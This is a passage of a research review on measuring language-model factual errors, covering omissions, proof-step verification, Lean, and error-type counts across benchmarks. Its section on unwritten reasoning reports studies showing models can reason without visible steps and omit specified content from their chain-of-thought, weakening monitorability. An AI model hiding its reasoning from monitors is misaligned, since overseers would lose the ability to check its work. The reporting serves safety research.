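In October 2025, Dejl and colleagues compared three methods that take a question, an answer and a set of documents, and list the relevant facts that the answer covers or misses. All three report factual recall, defined here as the share of these facts that the answer covers.

The inference-based method splits the answer and the documents into atomic facts and removes those irrelevant to the question. A language model then takes the facts in pairs and decides whether one implies the other. A document fact counts as covered if some fact in the answer implies it, either directly or through a chain of other facts. With R facts in the answer and C in the documents, this takes 2RC + C(C − 1) comparisons, or 2,360 when R is 10 and C is 40. The model judges each pair without the surrounding text, so it often misclassifies facts as covered or missing.

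The question-based method generates questions from the texts, answers each one first from the documents and then from the model's response, and compares the two answers. It only has to compare answers to the same question, and it can use the context of a whole passage. But it misses any fact that no question covers, and it sometimes counts one fact twice.

The end-to-end method puts everything in a single prompt and asks a language model for the two lists. It is the cheapest method, but its results are less detailed and depend more on the choice of model. In long documents, it sometimes listed a fact as missing because the answer used different wording.

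Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs from each method by hand. They also compared scores with labels on two datasets of conflicting texts, where they knew which texts each answer reflected:

| Method | Outputs with no errors | Best average match with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-based | 48% | Below both other methods |
| Question-based | 66% | 0.81 |
| End-to-end | 88% | 0.85 |

The simplest method did best, just as reading the whole text did best on MontageLie. But the question-based method's average match varied much less when the researchers changed the underlying model.

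The labels are a lenient test. In one dataset, if an answer reflected only one of two conflicting passages, any score between 0 and 1 counted as a match, whether it was 0.05 or 0.95. The manual check is stricter but covers only 50 outputs, all from short passages that disagree on one point. Neither test uses text that resembles a long medical record.

The researchers then gave five open models 500 questions from Reddit, each with three relevant web texts, and asked for comprehensive answers. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. So even with the sources provided, it left out between a sixth and nearly a third of the relevant facts, depending on the method. The question-based method probably gave lower scores because it divides the documents into more facts.

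Errors and omissions in the source documents affect the scores from all of these methods. If a web page contains a false claim, a model loses marks for sensibly leaving it out. An answer without the lithium warning can score 100 per cent if no page includes the warning.

### Is an omission a factual error?

One could accept all this evidence and still argue that omissions are failures of helpfulness, not factuality. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination would exclude omissions because it requires a false claim. Wu and colleagues also concede that the mistake may belong to the clinician who treats a model's plan as complete.

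The objection is right about open refusals. When Opus told the alprazolam patient that it would not provide a schedule, the patient knew what the reply left out. The reply may have been unhelpful, even dangerously so, but it did not create a false belief.

A summary can leave the reader with a false picture of what happened even if every sentence in it is true. A doctor who reads an emergency summary expects it to mention anything as serious as a stroke alert. If the summary omits the alert, the doctor will reasonably conclude that nobody suspected a stroke. Williams and colleagues also found a summary that omitted a concern about an overdose of Tylenol, a painkiller that can damage the liver.

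The same can happen when sources disagree. One test question that Dejl and colleagues used was whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One passage says it does and another says it does not. The model answered "yes". A verifier that found the first passage would mark this as supported, and the reader would not know that the sources disagreed.

An omission can fairly be called a factual problem if it would leave a careful reader who assumes that the text does the job it appears to do with a false belief that matters. Some of NOHARM's omissions would do this and others would not. A plan that leaves out an urgent test suggests that the patient does not need it, while a plan that leaves out routine follow-up may not mislead a doctor who would arrange it anyway.

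By this test, a text can avoid some misleading omissions by stating its limits. If a summary says "This summary covers treatment only", readers who might have assumed it was complete know that it leaves out other topics. A general disclaimer helps much less, because a patient who reads that the Drug A answer "may be incomplete" still has no reason to ask about lithium.

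## Flawed reasoning steps

An argument can start from true statements and still reach a conclusion that they do not support. Suppose a model writes the following about a patient, with an invented disease:

> Everyone with Disease X has a certain antibody. This patient has the antibody. The patient therefore has Disease X.

A textbook confirms the first sentence and a blood test confirms the second. But people without the disease can have the antibody too. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease. All 10 have the antibody, and so do 99 of the other 990. Of the 109 people with the antibody, only 10, or about 9 per cent, have the disease.

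Looking up the conclusion cannot show whether the inference is valid, because the conclusion is new and no page mentions it. A verifier would probably label it unsupported, which seems like the right result. But it would give a valid inference the same label. Suppose a second patient does not have the antibody, and the model concludes that she does not have the disease. This follows from the textbook's sentence, but no page mentions it either.

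*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution had shown that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d, but a later step treated this as showing that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample because it contains neither number's negative, yet its members have opposite signs. A search could not have caught the error, because S exists only inside this problem.

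### Checking one step at a time

To find flawed reasoning, a checker splits a solution into steps, judges each step given the ones before it, and reports the first one that fails.

Most researchers split reasoning into steps at every blank line, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Jury*. This can cut a calculation or a list of cases in half, so *Reasoning Jury* splits only at blank lines that directly follow the end of a sentence. A language model might choose better boundaries, but it may also change the text while inserting them.

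The judge is usually another language model. Under one prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the judge must read from the beginning, check that each step is correct and follows from earlier steps, the problem's assumptions, or a known theorem, and stop at the first failure. Human annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) may accept the use of a theorem only if the proof meets its conditions, and must treat plausible but unsupported claims cautiously.

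Other judges, called process reward models, give each step a score instead of writing a critique. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the first step that scores below 0.5 counts as the error, and a solution with no such step counts as correct.

The earlier steps matter because one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model has to solve 2x + 1 = 7 and then find x². The right answer is 9, but the model writes:

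| Step | Does it follow from the line before? | Is it true for this problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 8 | No | No |
| x = 4 | Yes | No |
| x² = 16 | Yes | No |

The last two steps are valid but useless, because they start from a false value. A checker that saw only "x² = 16" could not judge it without knowing what x was. Researchers count such steps differently. One common rule is to report only the first error. A stricter rule is to mark every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. The solution above has one error under the first rule and three under the second, so error rates from the two are not comparable.

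Barkallah and colleagues try to keep each check small without losing the context it needs. Their method rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. A model then checks each module, assuming that any earlier results it uses are correct. This keeps each conclusion with its premises, which splitting a text into atomic facts does not. In the olympiad example, the judge could compare "S cannot contain both d and −d" directly with the stronger claim about signs.

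In a test on competition problems with GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and a judge that read the whole solution each found around 90 per cent of the faulty steps over eight runs, but the modular method raised 28 per cent fewer false alarms per proof. Two simpler versions of the method, which graded each original step either alone or beside the whole solution, did worse than the full version.

### Right answers from wrong steps

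A flawed step can still lead to a correct answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method wrongly turns 46/64 into 4/4. A test that grades only final answers would count the first solution as correct. Researchers used this kind of test when they evaluated entity probes on mathematics.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding the first faulty step in a solution, gives an idea of how often this happened in 2024. The researchers, who are not the group that created MontageLie, collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the first error in each solution or declared it correct. If no three annotators agreed after five had tried, the researchers discarded the solution.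 They discarded about 30 per cent in all, even though the annotators had reference solutions.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, these shares contained a faulty step:

| Source of problems | Level | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Primary school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

The models are long out of date, so current rates may be much lower. But the pattern is a good reason not to treat a correct answer to a hard problem as evidence of sound reasoning.

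Flawed steps can still lead to right answers, which also affects how researchers train step judges. Math-Shepherd, one of the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, was trained on labels that estimate how often a step leads to the right final answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but always gives the right answer, 1/4, so this method would give the step the highest score.

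### Harder benchmarks

Later benchmarks use harder problems and stronger models:

| Benchmark | Texts | Who identified the errors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify (2025) | AI solutions to recent olympiad problems | Mathematical experts, most with advanced graduate education | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions |
| ArxivMathGradingBench (2026) | Research papers in mathematics | The papers' own authors, in revision notes | 109 errors in 100 papers |
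| FirstProofGradingBench (2026) | AI proofs of research problems | Expert referees | 24 errors in 16 proofs |

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 step by step. Annotation took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review. Steps that depended on a mistake also counted as wrong, and 780 of the 1,860 steps failed. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors. A score averaged over steps, like one averaged over atomic facts, can therefore make an invalid argument look partly sound.

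The main score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

balanced F1 = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

The table shows how well some of the 29 judges labelled every step, decided whether a whole solution was correct, and found the first error. A is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and R is the share of faulty items that it rejects. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
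|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4% | 28.2% | 2.5% |

Weak judges failed because they accepted almost everything. Llama's results imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of correct steps and rejected only 10 per cent of faulty ones. It had scored a respectable 58.0 per cent at finding first errors on ProcessBench, an easier benchmark, so that score was a poor guide to its performance here.

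Finding the first error was harder than deciding whether a solution contained one. GPT-5 and Gemini did better when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong. This raised GPT-5's score to 75.7 per cent and Gemini's to 62.8 per cent, perhaps because they inspected each step more closely, but some weaker judges did worse with this method.

Many of the errors that judges accepted also occur in less technical writing. In one solution, Gemini made a quantifier error by proving a claim for a single input and then stating it for all inputs. In another, Claude divided a problem into cases and left one out. Either error makes a proof invalid, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both.

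Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 per cent for labelling every step with the original instructions and 83.9 per cent with their own prompt. With that second prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 per cent. Most of the steps Opus flagged were faulty, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.4, so the best current judge would probably score higher.

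Combining judges can help. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b list defects separately, then had a model merge the lists or moderate a debate about them. This method beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points and cost at most 16 per cent as much as Opus. Pandit and colleagues had found almost no benefit from majority voting over several quick runs of a smaller model. The results may differ because a merged list can keep an error that only one judge noticed, which a majority vote would discard.

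A judge may also find the right step for the wrong reason. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly identified the second step of a problem about handshakes as wrong but gave 22 as the corrected answer, when it should have been 12. Hard2Verify would give full credit for locating the error.

FirstProofGradingBench also requires the right explanation. Its proofs come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and experts referee AI systems' solutions. Barkallah and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 could find the errors the referees had reported. When it checked each proof module by module, it found 66 per cent of them in a single run, and 77 per cent of its objections matched a referee's. When it read each proof as a whole, it found 54 per cent, and about the same share of its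 objections matched. There were only 24 errors, so the two methods differed by about three errors.

In published papers, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40 per cent of the known errors even after eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the authors' corrections, although some may have pointed to real errors that the authors had not reported. First Proof still relies on human reviewers. Thirty experts reviewed the submissions for its third batch, in October 2026, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

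### Less formal arguments

Reasoning steps in medicine and law are harder to judge because they often depend on unstated premises. Suppose a model writes that a lease requires written notice, that the tenant sent an email, and that the tenant therefore gave written notice. The conclusion follows only if an email counts as writing under that lease and the local law. A checker has to supply this missing premise before it can judge the step.

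Many good reasoning steps make a conclusion likely but not certain. A doctor may reasonably suspect pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray, then change the diagnosis after another test. The first inference would fail under the rules for a proof. A useful checker would have to assess whether the conclusion is stated with as much confidence as the evidence allows. This also matters when a writer treats a correlation as a cause.

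There is much less evidence on these arguments. DeltaBench, which Wang and colleagues also used, has 1,236 records covering science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. *SnapJudge* (2026) comes closer to research reports but covers only proofs. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of problems in proofs from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Twelve of the 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw were rated at least 5 out of 10, as were 2 of the 13 that reviewers had called correct.

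*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that recommends treatment for strokes. The system summarises the case, takes a model through four diagnostic steps based on clinical guidelines, and makes it choose from a fixed list of treatments. On average, 20.6 per cent of cases contained a hallucination with the system, compared with 33.6 per cent when the same models worked alone. The share with an omission was 24.5 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent.

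These results suggest that a fixed structure can make medical reasoning safer. But the researchers counted errors per case and did not label individual steps, so the rates do not show where the reasoning failed. The steps, the summary and the fixed list also changed together, so any of them could have contributed to the improvement.

### What a formal proof checker adds

A language model that judges a proof can be too lenient. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this problem. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and results already proved. It would reject a step that treated "S cannot contain both d and −d" as "all the numbers have the same sign".

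Lean could also check the reasoning about Disease X. It would accept the argument that the patient without the antibody does not have the disease, and reject the argument that the patient with the antibody does. But Lean does not check whether the premises are true. If the textbook were wrong and some people with the disease lacked the antibody, Lean would still accept the first argument.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean would then accept a trivial proof. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean. A person still has to compare the formal statement with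 the original question.

Proofs in ordinary language have the same weakness. Before looking for errors in the research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues had the model check whether each proof addressed the assigned problem at all. Their modular method also depends on rewriting the proof faithfully, so in some tests a model compared the rewritten proof with the original and corrected any differences. They use ordinary language because formal libraries do not cover all of modern mathematics, but this means giving up Lean's guarantee.

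### Steps that nobody writes down

All of these methods check only the steps that a model writes. Recent models can do more of the work without writing any steps. The UK AI Security Institute measured this with mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

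Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. That test does not measure how often models leave out steps without being told to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

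The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, which is a basic aim of training. Some architectural changes have the same effect.

Unwritten reasoning is a bigger problem for monitoring a model than for checking a proof. If every step of a written proof is valid, its conclusion follows from its premises however the model found it. But if a model answers "Start Drug A" and gives no reasons, a step checker has no steps to check. If the model were asked for reasons afterwards, a sound argument would support that answer, but it would not show that the model had reached the answer that way. It would therefore be weak evidence that the model's next unexplained answer was right.

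## What share of errors, and of harm, lies outside entities

In a 2024 count of errors in language models' answers, about 38 per cent were not entity errors. In the same data, that share ranges from about a quarter to more than half, depending on the model, whether an invented book counts as an entity error, and whether an opinion counts as an error. The researchers did not count omissions or flawed reasoning.

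Measuring the share of errors, or of harm, that lies outside entities requires errors that models made on their own, because researchers choose the mix in a benchmark with planted errors. *Halluverse-M^3*, for instance, has similar numbers of entity, relation and sentence errors in English because of how its developers built it.

### Summaries of the news

FRANK, the dataset that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021, contains 2,250 news summaries written by systems that are long out of date. Three crowd workers read each sentence, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose from seven types of error. The examples below are false versions of a passage about an Ebola vaccine that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved in 2019.

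| Type | Example | Closest of the five kinds of missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the vaccine | Relation error |
| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | None, unless two names have swapped roles |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 | None for a date or place, but a qualifier error for a lost "may" |
| Coreference | "They" refers to nobody in the text | Relation error, if it merges two people |
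| Discourse link | Scientists ran human trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA | False causal or temporal link |
| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Could be any kind |
| Grammatical | A sentence too garbled to understand | None |

The error types do not divide cleanly into entity and non-entity errors. FRANK, for example, counts swapped roles as an entity error, even though both names are right. It also has no type for omissions.

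The mix of errors also depended on the length of the summaries. In the CNN/DM part of the dataset, where summaries have about three sentences, 43 per cent contained an error, most often in an entity or a coreference. In the XSum part, where each summary is a single sentence, 92 per cent contained an error, most often something that was not in the article. XSum had no discourse link errors, because FRANK defines them as faulty links between statements and annotators had no such links to mark in a one-sentence summary.

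The mix of errors changed again as models improved. BERTSum and BART, both pretrained on large amounts of text, made errors in 23 and 27 per cent of their CNN/DM summaries, compared with 74 and 62 per cent for two older systems. Most of the improvement was in relations, entities and circumstances, so coreference and link errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. A share can rise this way without the errors becoming more common. If one system makes 20 entity errors and 5 link errors, and its successor makes 8 entity errors and 5 link errors, the share of link errors rises from 20 to 38 per cent.

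Pagnoni and colleagues then tested which automatic metrics tracked which errors by removing one group of errors at a time and measuring how far each metric's correlation with human judgement fell. The correlations were weak, at no more than 0.3 on the full dataset. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the summary and the article, mostly responded to material that was not in the article. FactCC, which was trained on artificial errors, was the best at tracking wrong relations, entities and circumstances, but it hardly responded to faulty links and coreferences. DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words, tracked those best. A developer who relied on FactCC would therefore have learned little about the errors that made up a growing share of BART's mistakes.

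Newspaper corrections give a rough idea of the mix of factual errors in human writing. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), one researcher sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and found 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers and 30 errors that needed a whole phrase rewritten. Corrections probably favour errors that an editor can fix in a line, so they are weak evidence of how common misleading omissions or causal claims are.

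### Answers to general questions

The figure of 38 per cent comes from FAVABench, a dataset that Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, built from answers to 200 prompts by ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2. Students marked each stretch of text that was false or that they could not verify, and gave it one of six types. The paper illustrates them with the footballer Lionel Messi:

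| Type | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Contradicted sentence | He was never captain of Argentina | about 19% | 19.9% |
| Invented | He is known for his "airplane kick" | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | He is the best player in the world | 9.9% | 5.8% |
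| Unverifiable | He sings to his family in his free time | 9.6% | 6.3% |

Across all three models, 48.3 per cent of errors were entity errors, 18.1 per cent were wholly contradicted sentences and 14.1 per cent were invented items. An invented kick or book is still a named item, and a search for it would find nothing. If invented items count as entity errors, the entity share rises to 62.4 per cent, which leaves 37.6 per cent of errors outside entities. On that count, the share outside ranges from 34 to 43 per cent for individual models.

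Other ways of counting are also reasonable. If "entity error" means only a wrong item in place of a right one, the share of errors outside entities rises to 51.7 per cent. If opinions and unverifiable statements don't count as errors, the share for Llama 2 70B falls from 35 to 26 per cent.

The paper's introduction overstates the share of errors other than entity errors, putting it at over 60 per cent. The published breakdown gives 51.7 per cent overall and 57.3 per cent for ChatGPT, the highest of the three models.

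The 38 per cent figure is also a poor estimate of how common the five kinds of missed error are. Mishra and colleagues excluded errors of common sense, numerical reasoning and logic, and had no type for omissions, false causes or dropped qualifiers. An annotator who noticed a false cause or a dropped qualifier had to choose another type. Relation errors look rare partly because a wrong attribution, such as Orwell's name on Huxley's book, counts as an entity error here too. The types can also be arbitrary, since the swap of roles in the PSG example would be an entity error under FRANK instead.

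### Short answers in Arabic

A larger and more recent count covers 4,000 answers by Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a small model designed for Arabic. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, had experts mark the errors in answers about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. They found 2,419 errors in 1,789 answers:

| Category | Share of errors | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
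| Factual contradiction | 58.9% | Wrong names, dates, numbers and places, but also wrong roles, causes and definitions |
| Context inconsistency | 27.4% | Unsupported claims, wrong citations and sources, unjustified detail |
| Factual fabrication | 11.1% | Invented people, sources, events and explanations |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant | 1.5% | Answers that are unusable or off the subject |
| Logical inconsistency | 1.1% | Invalid inferences, self-contradictions, false denials |

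If every contradiction and fabrication were an entity error, 30 per cent of the errors would lie outside entities. But the first category also contains false causes and wrong roles, which would raise the figure, and the second contains wrong citations, which would lower it. The paper defines 22 narrower types but gives no counts for them, so nobody can work out the share from its figures.

The figure for logic may be low, at 1.1 per cent, because the answers averaged only about 31 words, which leaves little room for an argument. The shares also depend on the choice of subjects. Context inconsistencies made up 60.9 per cent of the errors about Islamic knowledge, where answers often cite a verse or a scholar. Without that subject, their share of all errors would fall from 27 to about 14 per cent.

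### Court filings

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with citations that AI had invented. They also asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts. Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 per cent of their citations, compared with 1.23 per cent for the best versions of GPT-4o and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1.

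A citation counted as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. Citing a real case for a claim it does not support did not count, so the rates are a lower bound and cannot show how many errors lie outside entities.

Models may often misdescribe cases. For a separate dataset, Liu and colleagues checked 300 attempts by older models to state what a case decided, and only 42 were right. The models had received little more than a citation and a year, so the failure rate is probably much lower when a model can read the judgment.

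Researchers sometimes count invented items because they are easier to identify. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examines 189 answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. It reports that 381 mentions of laws and 295 of precedents were hallucinated, about 22 per cent of all such mentions. The researchers chose to count laws and precedents partly because these can be clearly distinguished. The count would not include a real law applied wrongly.

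*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about AI errors and separates invented cases from false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford describes another category, real cases that have since been overturned. A filing can name such a case correctly and describe it accurately but still mislead the court by leaving out that it was overturned.

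A personal web page, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, tallies 342 entries from the database. At least 54 per cent of them contain some error besides an invented case or citation. Invented cases or citations appear in 91 per cent of the entries, but more than half of those also contain another type of error, and the remaining 9 per cent contain only other types.

Counting individual errors gives a different picture from counting decisions. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers used ChatGPT, Charlotin's database lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation, so 44 per cent of the errors were not invented cases. For *Neal v. Frayer*, it lists one invented case, one false quotation and three misrepresentations, so the share was 80 per cent. Two cases cannot establish a typical rate, but a tally of decisions would record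 both as "includes an invented case".

The database also depends on what courts notice, and it probably undercounts misdescribed cases because they are harder to spot than invented ones. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which also ranks invented citations first, reports that the model is not identified in most incidents.

### Research reports and papers

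In long research reports, a statement can also be true but lack a proper citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a report. They counted a sentence as faulty if it needed a citation and its citations did not support it, then traced the cause. Hallucinations accounted for about 31 per cent of the errors in final reports by AI-Q, 11 per cent for MS-Agent and 95 per cent for TrajectoryKit, which used a smaller model. Nearly all the other errors were citation problems.

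"Hallucination" here means any statement that the agent's input does not support, whether the error is in a number or a cause, so the figures do not separate entity errors from relation errors. They do show how much the mix of errors can vary between systems doing the same job. GPT-5 mini made the judgements, which matched people's labels 76 per cent of the time in a test on 50 sentences.

Other researchers have described errors that a short list of types would miss. *DeepFact* (2026) includes a type for large relative gains on a tiny base. For example, a "50 per cent gain" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent is correct but sounds much more impressive than it is. In another example, a report says that Natural Questions, a real set of questions, requires several steps of reasoning. A person marked the sentence as contradicted because those questions usually need only one step, but a model judged it supported.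 A count based on that model's judgments would have missed the error.

People miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated answers to scholarly questions. Before seeing a list of error types, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. One noticed a faulty citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. The experts found more errors with the list.

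Numbers are the clearest example of why "outside entities" is hard to define. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers by nine AI research agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. The agents had run their own experiments, and all their files were available. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers and found that about four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

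A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. One paper, for example, reported 0.1000 as a result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

These are all entity errors if classified by which words need changing, because the number is wrong. But most of them attach a real number to the wrong experiment, which makes them relation errors if classified by what went wrong. The second classification is more useful for predicting what a check will miss. An entity check that looks up whether a number exists would pass most of these errors, while one that tests whether the number is correct in its sentence could catch them.

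### Comparing the denominators

These counts differ in what they divide by and in how well the annotators agreed. Several papers report agreement as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement observed − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 80 per cent of items and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

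| Count | Models and texts | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Older summarization systems, news | Sentence | κ 0.58 on whether there is an error, 0.39 on its type |
| Mishra and colleagues | ChatGPT and Llama 2, general questions | Marked stretch of text | 75% on errors, 60% on type |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Fanar-1-9B, Arabic questions | Marked stretch of text | κ 0.92 on errors, 0.86 on category |
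| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT versions, legal documents | Case citation | Looked up in legal databases |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three multi-agent systems, web research | Sentence needing a citation | κ 0.71 on the type of problem |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Nine research agents, scientific papers | Number | κ 0.89 on 48 claims |

Agreement for the Arabic answers is high partly because the second group reviewed the first group's labels. For FRANK and FAVABench, disagreement about error types is large enough to make small differences between types unreliable. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, compared FRANK with another set of labels for the same XSum summaries. After they translated both sets into one scheme, the mixes of errors still looked very different, partly because of the translation itself. They also left discourse errors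 out of the scheme because they were uncommon, and treated summaries whose only fault was an omission as factually consistent.

Newer labels are not necessarily more reliable. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-70B to label about 100,000 summaries by ten models. Most errors involved entities or material from outside the source, much as in XSum. The paper used a model partly because people agree poorly on detailed labels. In the human datasets it lists, kappa was at most 0.49, and only 0.11 for two doctors assessing medical summaries. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector missed 2,524 errors that people had marked, and GPT-5.4 classified 64 per cent of these as annotators' mistakes. GPT-5.4 could also be wrong, so many of the disputed errors have no reliable label.

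The unit can change a rate more than the choice of model does. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that search legal texts before answering. On questions about European data protection law, one system using GPT-5 had hallucinations in 1.5 per cent of its claims but 20.1 per cent of its answers. Both figures are plausible, because its answers averaged about 18 claims. If errors were spread at random, the share of answers with at least one would be:

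1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ = 0.24

The actual share was slightly lower because some answers contained several errors. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second figure, but a developer comparing answers of different lengths may prefer the first.

Omissions are harder to fit into any of these counts. NOHARM, the benchmark of medical advice, found that more than 80 per cent of severe errors were omissions, but it counted actions that specialists had listed, not sentences. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, two of them false, and omits 12 of the 40 actions a specialist listed as necessary. Checking each sentence would find two errors and no omissions. Adding the missing actions would make omissions 12 of 14 errors, or 86 per cent. If the specialist had grouped the actions into ten broader ones, with three missing, the share for the same answer would be 3 of 5, or 60 per cent.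 Neither study therefore supports comparing NOHARM's 80 per cent with FAVABench's 38 per cent.

### Common errors and harmful errors

An error can be common and harmless, or rare and dangerous. If there are nₖ errors of kind k, and hₖ is the average harm each one does, that kind's share of the total harm is:

nₖhₖ ÷ Σⱼ nⱼhⱼ

The sum in the denominator includes every kind of error. Suppose a set of medical answers contains 80 entity errors and 20 others. All are mild except two of the 20, which are omitted warnings and are severe. With the weights that NOHARM uses, 1 for a mild error and 24 for a severe one, the 20 non-entity errors account for 66 of the 146 points, or 45 per cent of the harm.

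If the two severe errors are instead wrong doses, they are entity errors, and the 20 others carry only 14 per cent of the harm. A misplaced decimal point can kill a patient, so errors outside entities are not necessarily more dangerous. In the GPT-4 emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied, inaccuracies were much rarer than omissions but had slightly more potential for harm on average.

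Harm also depends on whether somebody catches the error in time. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered the invented cases and imposed a fine of $5,000. A real case with a false description is harder to spot and might influence a ruling. Nobody can estimate that harm from a database of errors that courts noticed.

Some studies record severity, but not in a way that shows what share of harm lies outside entities. Das and colleagues report contradicted claims separately because they consider them worse than unsupported ones. They give the GPT-5 system above, on civil law questions, a rate of 6.1 per cent for contradicted claims and 1.2 per cent for claims that were contradicted or unsupported. The second rate should include the first, so at least one of them must be wrong or use a different definition.

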